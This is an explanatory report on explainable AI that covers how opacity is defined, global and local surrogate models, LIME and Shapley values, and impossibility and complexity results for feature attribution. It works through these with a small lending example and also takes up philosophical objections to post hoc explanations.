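# Using machine learning to explain opaque models to scientists, policymakers and affected people

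## What is opaque, to whom, and what an explanation has to connect

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learned models understandable to people. Banks, hospitals, courts and laboratories use such models to score loan applications, diagnose disease, estimate the risk of reoffending and sort measurements, and many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow. One common response is to apply machine learning to the model itself, either by fitting a simpler model to it or by training another model to describe it in words. This report calls the complicated model the *target model* and whatever produces the explanation the *explainer*. Philosophers of science have joined the discussion because it depends on what an explanation is and when someone can be said to understand something, which are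 both old questions in their field.

### How a model comes to compute a function nobody wrote

The creators of a traditional program settle its predictions by writing its rules. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a survey of the philosophical literature, point out that the creators of a learned model specify only how it is to learn. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the procedure for a neural network. Researchers first choose an architecture: how many simple units ("neurons") the network has and how they connect in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. An architecture therefore stands for a whole family of functions, one for every setting of the weights, and training picks a member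 of the family. The weights start at random values. The learning algorithm takes an example with a known answer (a photograph of a mole, say, with the label "benign"), measures the network's error with a loss function $L$, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i^{\text{old}} - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\epsilon$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this step many times over the training data. If the resulting function also predicts well on a separate set of examples, researchers accept it; if not, they change the settings and train again.

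People choose a model's architecture, data, loss and update rule, but training computes the weights, so nobody writes the function itself. Models typically have millions of weights, and the largest networks have trillions, according to Buijsman and Durán (2024) in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. The developers can print out every weight, but they can't tell from the values which patterns in the data the function uses.

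### Opaque to whom

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation and predates the boom in deep learning. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time unless that person then knows all of its "epistemically relevant elements". A complete claim that a network is opaque therefore has to specify to whom and when. Humphreys also calls a process *essentially* opaque to anyone whose nature rules out their ever knowing all of these elements. Which elements are relevant can also vary from person to person. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to count.

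The word "all" makes Humphreys's definition very demanding, and he leaves readers to work out definitions of partial opacity. The definition also covers only knowledge, but a developer who knows every weight may still not understand what the network is doing. Beisbart and Räz therefore mention a broader sense, in which a method is opaque if it tends to resist epistemic access, particularly understanding. The two senses can be combined by defining opacity as a given person's inability to know or understand the elements of a process that matter for judging it.

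Why might a person be in that position? Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, takes over a list of three sources from Jenna Burrell, who studied opacity in machine learning in 2016:

- **Secrecy.** The owner treats the code as a trade secret.
- **Lack of technical training.** The code may be public, but most people cannot read it, and this holds for algorithms much simpler than neural networks.
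- **Complexity.** The developers themselves, with full access and full training, cannot say why the system does what it does or why it is reliable.

Different kinds of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and teaching or a plainer account helps people without training, but neither does much for the developers. A system can also be opaque for one reason and not another. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow (Doboszewski and Elder 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin).

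Opacity is hard to remove when it comes from a model's complexity, and developers openly admit to this problem. On the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic introduces its research by saying that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally. By September 2026, every leading AI laboratory had a team trying to find out what its own systems were doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

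Humphreys attributed opacity to the speed and complexity of the computations. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed is irrelevant, because even a trivial calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, and anyone can check it afterwards from the logs. Size matters more, since checking a big program line by line could take longer than a human lifetime. Even someone who finished might not see how the steps combine to produce the result. Creel therefore separates three kinds of knowledge about a computation and argues that a person can have any of them without the others.

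A computational system can be opaque at three levels. The first is the algorithm, the high-level rule that takes inputs to outputs. Climate modelers can lose sight of it when years of local software patches accumulate in a model that looks well organized on paper. The second is how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same function in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. The third is the particular run, with its hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the program will not reveal that this has happened.

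Neural networks fit this scheme in a slightly odd way. Someone who has the weights can, at least for a smaller network, trace an image through every unit and correctly predict the output. That person also knows the learning algorithm, but lacks the *learned* algorithm, which is the rule, in any form a human could use, by which this network tells one class of image from another.

The learning process is opaque too. Stein and Raidl distinguish *prediction opacity*, our ignorance of which real-world patterns the finished function encodes, from *learning opacity*, our failure to understand how the weights evolve during training. They attribute learning opacity to three properties of training: it is sensitive to how researchers draw the starting weights, each weight's update depends on all the other weights, and everything depends on the training data. As evidence of the sensitivity to starting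 weights, they cite experiments from 2010 and 2015. In one, changing the parameters of the random distribution changed the test error by as much as 12%; in another, a network that learned under one starting scheme failed to learn at all under a second. Researchers have complete access to the training process and still mostly guess at good settings. Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how such systems learn. The experiments on starting weights more directly support a weaker claim, that practitioners cannot foresee what their choices will do.

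### Understanding a model, and understanding the world with it

Suppose a network classifies photographs of moles as benign or malignant. A dermatologist could ask why the network called this mole malignant, which is a question about software, or what makes moles malignant, which is a question about skin. Buijsman and Durán describe this as the difference between explaining the process that led to a prediction and explaining the phenomenon that the model predicts. Another pair of terms, from the philosopher Emily Sullivan's work, is understanding *of* the model and understanding *with* the model.

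Beisbart and Räz describe a disagreement over whether we must understand a model to understand the phenomenon it models. One view is that understanding has to rest on intelligible means. We may be able to use a black box to find out whether a tumor is cancerous, but if nobody understands the box, nobody understands tumors any better. Sullivan disagrees, arguing that a programmer can use a routine that computes factorials and lose nothing by not knowing how it was implemented. For Sullivan, the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of insight into how the model relates to the thing it models. In the case of melanoma, Sullivan argues, even our limited knowledge of the network can improve our understanding of the disease if link uncertainty is low.

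The factorial is an easy case, though, because everybody knows which function the code computes and only the implementation is hidden. With a trained classifier, the function itself is in question. Sullivan's position therefore depends heavily on independent evidence about the link between model and world, which is a good reason to keep that link separate from the others.

### The chain from phenomenon to reader

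Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, provide a convenient notation. Let $f$ be the true relation in the world, for instance between the appearance of a mole and its malignancy. Training produces a target model $h$ that approximates $f$. An explainer $E$ takes $h$ and produces an explanation $g = E(h)$, which approximates $h$. With the arrows running from the thing that approximates to the thing approximated:

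$$f \longleftarrow h \longleftarrow g$$

The explanation $g$ can take many forms. A *feature attribution* lists how much each input contributed to one output. A *surrogate* is a short decision tree or linear formula that imitates the target model's outputs. An explanation can also be a sentence about the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes at one layer while it processes an input. Oh and Jin insist that in every case $g$ is a model of $h$, because it is easy to mistake $g$ for a second, more legible model of $f$.

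Each link has its own test. *Reliability* is how well the predictions of $h$ match what happens in the world. *Faithfulness* is whether $g$ correctly reports what $h$ computes or relies on. (Neither test asks whether $h$ works the way the phenomenon works, and a large gap between model and world opens up there.)

A third word, *fidelity*, refers to how often or how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the target model. Fleisher uses "faithful" for this matching of outputs, whereas Oh and Jin use it for a correct report of what goes on in the model. A surrogate can be faithful in the first sense but not the second. For example, if a lender's low-income applicants all live in one district and its other applicants all live elsewhere, a surrogate that uses only the district could reproduce every decision of a target model that uses only income. Its fidelity on those applicants would be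 perfect, but it would misrepresent what the target model relies on.

Oh and Jin's chain ends at $g$. But if opacity is always relative to a person, an explanation that nobody understands doesn't reduce it, so the chain needs a reader at the end. In the lender example, each link can fail separately. The target model $h$ may predict repayment badly. The explanation $g$, "your income was too low", may misreport what drove the score. Or both may be accurate, and the applicant may still wrongly conclude that a slightly higher salary would have secured the loan.

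### What different readers want

Fleisher defines interpretability and explainability relative to a stakeholder. A model is interpretable *for a stakeholder* if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree, and explainable *to a stakeholder* if it comes with an explanation that enables that person to understand why the model made its decision. How much understanding is sufficient depends on what the person is trying to do.

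A scientist wants to catch errors and learn something about $f$. Creel gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second and a sorting procedure keeps only about 100. Physicists considered using deep learning for the sorting. Some called the idea "a nightmare" because they would no longer be able to reconstruct why the system had discarded an event, and such a classifier would probably offer little insight into new physics.

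Not every scientist needs $g$ to check for errors, however. Doboszewski and Elder studied black hole imaging, where data arrive faster than astronomers can analyze them (observations from 2021 yielded a published image only in 2025), which makes the speed of machine learning attractive. They argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque method without examining its inner workings if other methods independently check its results, and that there is little need to push for explainable methods in such settings. They worry more about opacity earlier in the process, in the physical simulations of the plasma around the black hole at the center of our galaxy. Their argument concerns trust in a result, and a scientist who wants to know what the model has learned about the phenomenon still has a use for an explanation.

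A policymaker has to decide whether anyone may use a system, for what purposes and under what checks. That requires an account of the system's data and of how $h$ behaves across a population. Creel discusses risk scores that use prior arrests to predict reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the arrest records carry that bias into sentencing. A regulator with a perfect description of the algorithm and its code could still miss this bias, because it comes from the data.

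An affected person, someone the model or its user makes a decision about, usually has no interest in the population. Fleisher says such a person may want to contest the decision, seek some remedy, or get a better result next time. A refused applicant needs a reason that is true of the decision and that they can follow. Beisbart and Räz add that affected people arguably want the reasons that *justify* the decision, which requires some explanation of how the model reached it but not a full account of how the model works.

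### One decision or the whole model, afterwards or from the start

These needs call for different kinds of explanation. A *global* explanation approximates the target model over its full range of inputs. A *local* explanation covers a single output, or inputs close to a given one. Popular tools such as LIME and Shapley values are mostly used for local explanations. The refused applicant mainly needs a local explanation and the policymaker a global one, while the scientist may want either.

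Explanations of individual decisions may not add up to an understanding of the whole model. Creel points out that a program may have a few paths from input to output that are easy to trace and many more that are not. In the extreme case, the only traceable path is the one that immediately produces an error message, and nobody would call that program transparent. Similarly, a hundred clear explanations of individual loan decisions do not establish what the model will do with the next applicant.

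The other distinction is between explaining a model after it is built and using a model that people can read directly. In *post hoc* explanation, an explainer produces $g$ and leaves the target model unchanged. Rudin argues that for many tasks, readable models such as short decision trees or linear formulas are accurate enough to make the opaque model unnecessary. A demanding test of readability, which Creel quotes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a human could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A small decision tree passes this test but one with ten thousand branches fails, so a model can be unreadable even if it belongs to a type usually considered readable.

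With a readable model, $h$ and $g$ are the same object, so there is no question of whether one is faithful to the other. An explainer adds a process between $h$ and the reader. If it produces a five-term formula, the reader can at least inspect the formula. If the explainer is itself a large trained network, it is also opaque by Humphreys's definition, and the reader has to judge two opaque processes instead of one.

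## Fitting a simpler model to an opaque one

The most direct way to explain an opaque model is to fit a simpler one to its outputs. Global surrogates, LIME and Shapley values all do this. They use only the opaque model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any model that someone can query.

A very small model makes it possible to check each method by hand. A lender's model sees two facts about each applicant: whether they have a stable job and whether they have recently moved house. Half of the applicants have stable jobs, 10% have moved, and the two facts are independent. The model decides as follows:

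| Job | Recent move | Share of applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | No | 45% | Approve |
| Stable | Yes | 5% | Refuse |
| Unstable | No | 45% | Refuse |
| Unstable | Yes | 5% | Approve |

Learned models often contain interactions like the one in the last row, where the effect of one input depends on another, though nobody would write that row on purpose. The second row describes the applicant to keep in mind, who has a stable job, moved recently and was refused.

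### A short tree for the whole model

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, describes a *global surrogate* as a simpler model meant to give approximately the same output as the target, $g(x) \approx h(x)$. To build one, a developer runs the target model on many inputs, records its answers and trains a short decision tree or list of rules on them. The lender's surrogate therefore learns from the model's decisions, not from whether anyone repaid a loan. Finally, the developer measures fidelity on new inputs.

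A tree with one split can split on either the move or the job. Splitting on the move doesn't help, because the model approves half of the movers and half of everyone else. Splitting on the job gives the rule "approve if the job is stable", which agrees with the model for both groups of non-movers, so its fidelity is 45% + 45% = 90%. Among movers its fidelity is 0%, and it predicts approval for our refused applicant.

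The 90% also depends on who applies. If half of the applicants had moved, the same rule would match only 50% of the model's decisions. Measuring fidelity separately for movers would reveal the failure, but only if someone thought to check that group.

Splitting both job groups again by the move would make this surrogate perfect. Adding splits doesn't help much with realistic models, because a tree that distinguishes every combination of 30 yes/no inputs has more than a billion leaves. Páez adds that trees are very sensitive to small changes in the training data, because a different split near the top alters everything below it. Páez still thinks global surrogates are a better approach to opacity than explanations of single decisions, and gives examples doctors and judges could readily use, such as weighted checklists and a tree for diabetes risk.

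Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, object to the whole approach. If a surrogate had the same variables and mechanism as the target, they argue, the target would not be a black box and would need no surrogate. Any surrogate of a real black box is therefore either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This seems right about complete faithfulness, but it leaves room for a surrogate with known limits. "Among people who haven't moved, the model approves those with stable jobs" is exactly true of 90% of the lender's applicants and makes no claim about the rest. (Some philosophers go further and defend even the false parts of a surrogate as useful idealizations.)

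### A linear formula for one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME imitates the target model only near one input $x$. It first describes $x$ in components that a person would recognize, such as the presence of a word in a text or of a patch in an image. It then makes altered copies of $x$ by switching off random components, runs the target model on each copy, gives more weight to copies that are closer to $x$, and fits a simple model to the results:

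$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(h, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(h,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(h(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $G$ is the family of simple models, usually linear formulas. An altered copy is written $z$, and $z'$ is its description as a string of ones and zeros. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the copy and the original grows, and the user chooses the width $\sigma$. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, for instance by capping the number of components in the formula.

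For the refused applicant there are only four possible copies. Let $z'_1$ be 1 if the copy keeps the stable job and 0 if it switches to an unstable one, and let $z'_2$ do the same for the move. Choose $\sigma$ so that each change halves the weight. The original then has weight 1 and output 0 (refusal), the two copies with one change have weight ½ and output 1 (approval), and the copy with both changes has weight ¼ and output 0. The best-fitting linear formula is

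$$g(z') = \tfrac{8}{9} - \tfrac{1}{3} z'_1 - \tfrac{1}{3} z'_2$$

This formula gives the applicant a score of 2/9, which is nearer to refusal than approval, and 5/9 after either change alone. So LIME correctly indicates that either change would help, and by the same amount. But the formula gives 8/9 after both changes, when the model would refuse. A linear formula adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent the interaction between the two changes.

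The coefficients also depend heavily on the width. If each change multiplies the weight by $q$ instead of ½, both coefficients become $-(1-q)/(1+q)$. With $q = 0.1$ they are about −0.82, and with $q = 1$, where distance makes no difference, they are zero. The same refusal can therefore appear to result from two strong factors or from none, depending on a setting the applicant will never see.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fail if the target model is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, and they suggest telling the user how well the formula fits the copies. The choice of components also limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for example, no list of image patches will explain why. LIME can still find serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and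 "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was relying on an accident of the dataset, which the accuracy score had not revealed.

### Dividing one output among the inputs

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time in a random order. Each member gets credit for how much the winnings change when they join, averaged over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this idea as the basis of SHAP, now a standard tool for feature attribution. The inputs are the team members, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the inputs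 in the set $S$ are known. With $F$ for the set of all inputs, the credit for input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

For the refused applicant, we need four averages. With nothing known, the approval rate is 0.5. With only the stable job known, it is 0.9, because 90% of people with stable jobs haven't moved. With only the move known it is 0.5, and with both known it is 0. There are two joining orders, so each input's value is the average of two changes:

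$$\phi_{\text{job}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9 - 0.5) + (0 - 0.5)\big] = -0.05$$

$$\phi_{\text{move}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5 - 0.5) + (0 - 0.9)\big] = -0.45$$

The values add up to −0.5, the difference between the base rate of 0.5 and the applicant's score of 0. Changing either the job or the move alone reverses the refusal, but the move's value is nine times as large, which could easily lead a reader to think the job hardly mattered. The job's value is small because it averages a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 0.5, which nearly cancel out.

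The imbalance between the two values comes from the other applicants. If a share $m$ of them had moved, the values would be $-m/2$ for the job and $-(1-m)/2$ for the move. With $m = 0.9$, the job would get −0.45 and the move −0.05, although the model's predictions for this applicant, and for every possible change to their application, would be the same. Shapley values measure how the applicant's facts shift the prediction away from the population's average. That is reasonable to want to know, but it isn't what the applicant needs to know to get a loan.

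The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that assign each input a number and add the numbers up, and they require three properties. The sum must match the model's output (local accuracy), an absent input must get zero (missingness), and an input's number must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination (consistency). Only Shapley values satisfy all three. Lundberg and Lee criticize LIME's weights as heuristic and show that the same kind of regression produces Shapley values with a different set of weights. In the lender example, this regression has to match 0.5 with neither fact known and 0 with both known, and come as close as it can to 0.9 and 0.5 with only one known. It again gives −0.05 and −0.45.

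The theorem settles how to divide the credit once someone has chosen $v$, but not what it means for an input to be unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two common answers. *Interventional* Shapley values fill in the unknown inputs from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. *Conditional* values fill them in from people who share the known inputs. The two are equal only if the inputs are independent, as job and move are here.

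Conditional and interventional Shapley values differ for the lender in the previous section, whose model uses only income and whose low-income applicants all live in one district. Conditional values split the credit equally between income and district, even though the model doesn't use district. Interventional values give all the credit to income, but computing them requires running the model on low-income residents of the other district, who don't exist. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, then often approximate it by assuming independence, which in effect computes the interventional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every paper name the version it uses. That would prevent a good deal of confusion with almost no effort, though neither version would answer the applicant's question.

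*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) offers a more ambitious repair. It attributes the change in output between two specified inputs and considers only the combinations that lie between them, so the rest of the population doesn't affect the result. It also keeps interactions separate from individual effects. Suppose we compare our applicant with someone who has an unstable job and no move. Changing the job alone adds 1, changing the move alone adds 1, and the interaction subtracts 2, so an applicant with both changes is still refused. These three numbers fully describe the lender's rule near this applicant. The ordinary Shapley calculation would split the interaction equally between the two inputs, giving each a total of zero.

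Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation runs over all $2^p$ subsets of $p$ inputs, and the problem is NP-hard in general, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes. (Most computer scientists believe that the running time of any algorithm for an NP-hard problem explodes as the problem grows.) Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

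### When attributions cannot beat guessing

How much can someone infer about a model from its attributions? Consider a second lender, whose model produces an approval score between 0 and 1. It gives every mover a score of 0. Among people who haven't moved, it gives those with stable jobs 4/9 and those with unstable jobs 2/3. The average score is 0.45 × 4/9 + 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.5, as before. For an applicant with a stable job and a recent move, the four averages are now 0.5 with nothing known, 0.4 with the job known, 0 with the move known and 0 with both. So

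$$\phi_{\text{job}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.4-0.5)+(0-0)\big] = -0.05, \qquad \phi_{\text{move}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-0.5)+(0-0.4)\big] = -0.45$$

Both lenders refuse this applicant, with the same base rate and the same attributions, but changing jobs would reverse the decision only at the first lender. Someone who sees only the attributions can't tell which lender they are dealing with.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline population. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated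 Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the slope of the output along a path from a baseline to the case.

Now suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as an applicant's income increases slightly, and has only the attributions to go on. The user adopts some rule for deciding. Its sensitivity is the rate at which it correctly detects a falling output, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly recognizes a rising one, both in the worst case over all models of each kind. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

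$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviors, such as whether or not the output responds to an input. The proof works much like the second lender example. It keeps the model's behavior near the applicant fixed and changes its behavior far away, at input values that occur in the baseline population, until the attribution reaches any chosen number. A model that rises near the applicant and one that falls there can therefore have identical attributions.

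The theorem applies only when inputs can take many values, so the two lenders illustrate it but are not instances of it. It also requires a family of models whose functions can bend in the required places. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and attributions describe linear models correctly.

Networks aren't usually trained to be deceptive, so attributions might work well on the ones people use even if they fail in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five datasets of tables and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks, picked 20 examples and varied single inputs to measure how the output responded. They then checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the response, and whether there was much response at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment.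 Simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the case), did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but on images every method was near chance. These were small, standard networks, so the exact results may not carry over to other models, but they suggest that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in practice.

An alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and query the model about it. With two queries, the refused applicant can learn what a change of job or of address would do. Bilodeau and colleagues consider how to test whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. Testing about 20,000 random variations detects a real response more than 90% of the time, and never raises a false alarm because a model that ignores the watermark never responds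 to it. The number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so this method suits narrow questions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can still advance science, and interprets the result as support for methods built for a particular task over general-purpose ones.

### Explanations that conflict or change

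LIME gave the refused applicant's job and move equal weight, while SHAP gave the move nine times as much weight as the job. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things because they define closeness and absence differently.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 88% almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 84% had often found that the methods disagreed. They rarely compared the numbers themselves, which they knew were on different scales. They were bothered when two methods picked out different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

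Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures, such as the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, and compared six methods on four datasets. The methods often disagreed across different types of models and data. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

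Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that agreement between methods is a good criterion for trust but not enough by itself, because all the methods may agree and be wrong. The lender example illustrates this. If half of the applicants had moved, SHAP would give job and move −0.25 each, and LIME would still give them −1/3 each. The two methods would agree that the inputs matter equally. Both would also imply that changing job *and* address is the best plan, but the lender would refuse an applicant who did both. Schuster and Boge therefore first require each method to give consistent results across related uses of that method.

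Many methods fail that requirement. Repeating LIME's random sampling can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined this source of uncertainty. Páez cites experiments in which several methods made incorrect attributions after a constant was added to all the input data, a common step that did not affect the model's performance. Other studies that Páez reviews show that people can also manipulate attributions deliberately.

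Attributions can also change when a developer retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses two strongly correlated inputs, annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. Training from different random seeds can produce equally good models, some of which rely more on income and others more on the ratio. If a developer retrains the model 20 times, SHAP may rank income first in about half of the runs and the ratio first in the rest. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

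They also proved that no method can rank correlated inputs in a way that is faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties. If equally good models rely on the inputs in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change when the model does. Their solution is to allow ties. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models cuts the rate of reversals to below 1%, and inputs that the data cannot separate are ranked as tied.

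Whether this is an improvement depends on who needs the explanation. A scientist who wants to know what the data support is better off with the tie, since a strict order would only have reflected the random seed. But one particular model scored the refused applicant, and an average over 25 models may misdescribe it. The right ranking for the applicant may be the one for that model, even if another model would give a different one.

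### Why short, exact explanations are hard to find

One way to avoid these difficulties is to require explanations that come with a proof. A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a set of inputs whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other inputs take. For the refused applicant, the stable job isn't sufficient, because the lender approves people with stable jobs who haven't moved recently. The recent move isn't sufficient either. Only the two together guarantee a refusal, so the sufficient reason correctly shows the job's role, which the value of −0.05 did not.

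People can follow a short reason more easily than a long one, so the natural task is to find the smallest. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, bring together earlier and new results on how hard this is for a single decision:

| Type of model | Checking that a given set is sufficient | Finding the smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
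| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The other labels mark problems that, on standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can solve. Neural networks are the hardest case because there are exponentially many sets to consider, and checking even one of them is intractable. The smallest set may also not be unique. A model with $n$ inputs can have on the order of $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ different minimal reasons for one decision, so two explainers could give the same applicant different reasons that are both correct.

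In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the corresponding problem inside a network, that of finding a *circuit*, a small part of the network that accounts for some behavior. Oh says that the tasks in both lines of work are typically NP-hard or worse, which rules out strong guarantees of fidelity except in very restricted cases.

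These theorems concern finding the shortest possible explanation in the hardest cases. An applicant can usually make do with a short reason, even if it isn't the shortest. Bassan and colleagues describe a simple procedure that starts with all the inputs and drops them one at a time, as long as the rest remain sufficient. It ends with a set from which no input can be dropped, though a smaller set may exist. Each check on a neural network still requires a proof about the network, so large networks still need a lot of computation. The results are therefore an objection to promises of short, exact explanations of arbitrary models, and much less of one to approximate explanations presented as approximate.

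Relaxing the guarantee makes part of the problem tractable. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) require only that a set of inputs preserve the output with a certain probability. To explain a whole model, they average this probability over a fixed dataset. They prove that an algorithm can then find, in polynomial time, a set with no unnecessary inputs, even for a neural network. The same task remains NP-hard for single decisions.

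The lender example illustrates the difference. Suppose we pick an applicant at random, keep some of their facts fixed and redraw the others from the population. The chance that the decision stays the same is 0.5 with nothing fixed, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 with the job fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Averaged over applicants, fixing another input never lowers this probability, so a search can safely remove inputs one by one. For the refused applicant alone, the chance of a refusal is 0.5 with nothing fixed but only 0.1 with the stable job fixed. Adding an input can therefore make a single-case explanation worse, and a step-by-step search can fail.

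Someone who asks for an 80% guarantee about the whole model will therefore get the answer "job". That answer is quick to compute and could satisfy a policymaker who wants to know what drives most of the lender's decisions, but for our applicant it preserves the refusal only 10% of the time.

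## Whether a simplified and partly false explanation can give understanding

The answer "job" is easy to grasp and right about most of the lender's decisions, but wrong about our refused applicant. Most surrogates likewise leave things out, compute their outputs differently from the target model, and sometimes give a different answer. Does someone who relies on a surrogate understand the target model a little, or do they only have a plausible story about it?

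### The rationalization objection

Some critics think post hoc explainers account for a model's predictions much as people often account for their own behavior, with reasons that had nothing to do with it. Fleisher quotes a 2021 *Science* article on medical AI in which Babic and colleagues called explainability "fool's gold", because the rationales it produces need not be the actual reasons for a prediction, or have any causal connection with it. A doctor who reads one may get a false impression of understanding the system, which Babic and colleagues called "ersatz understanding".

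Fleisher turns this suspicion into an argument:

1. A surrogate does not compute its outputs in the way the target model does.
2. A surrogate does not reproduce the target model's outputs perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

It follows that surrogates probably don't provide significant understanding. Babic and colleagues made the stronger claim that surrogates provide only ersatz understanding, which isn't understanding at all. The weaker conclusion is easier to defend, and it would still mean that surrogates are useless for their intended purposes.

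The dispute is about whether the differences in method and output between a surrogate and its target model prevent understanding. Nobody disputes that these differences exist. LIME fits linear formulas to networks because the networks are too complicated to read, and a readable surrogate that matched every output would make the target model unnecessary.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere, since a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong has little reason to trust it in any given case.

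This argument, like the similar one from Afroogh and colleagues, counts against a surrogate offered as a stand-in for the whole model, but not against a true statement about part of the model.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using the wrong feature, like the one that replaced income with district. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the explanation "this model predicts you will be arrested because you are black" could fit the scores well and still be false. Rudin would call such results "summaries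 of predictions" and keep the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model computes.

Other explanations are accurate but give too little information. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a classification, but it does not explain how the network used those parts. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

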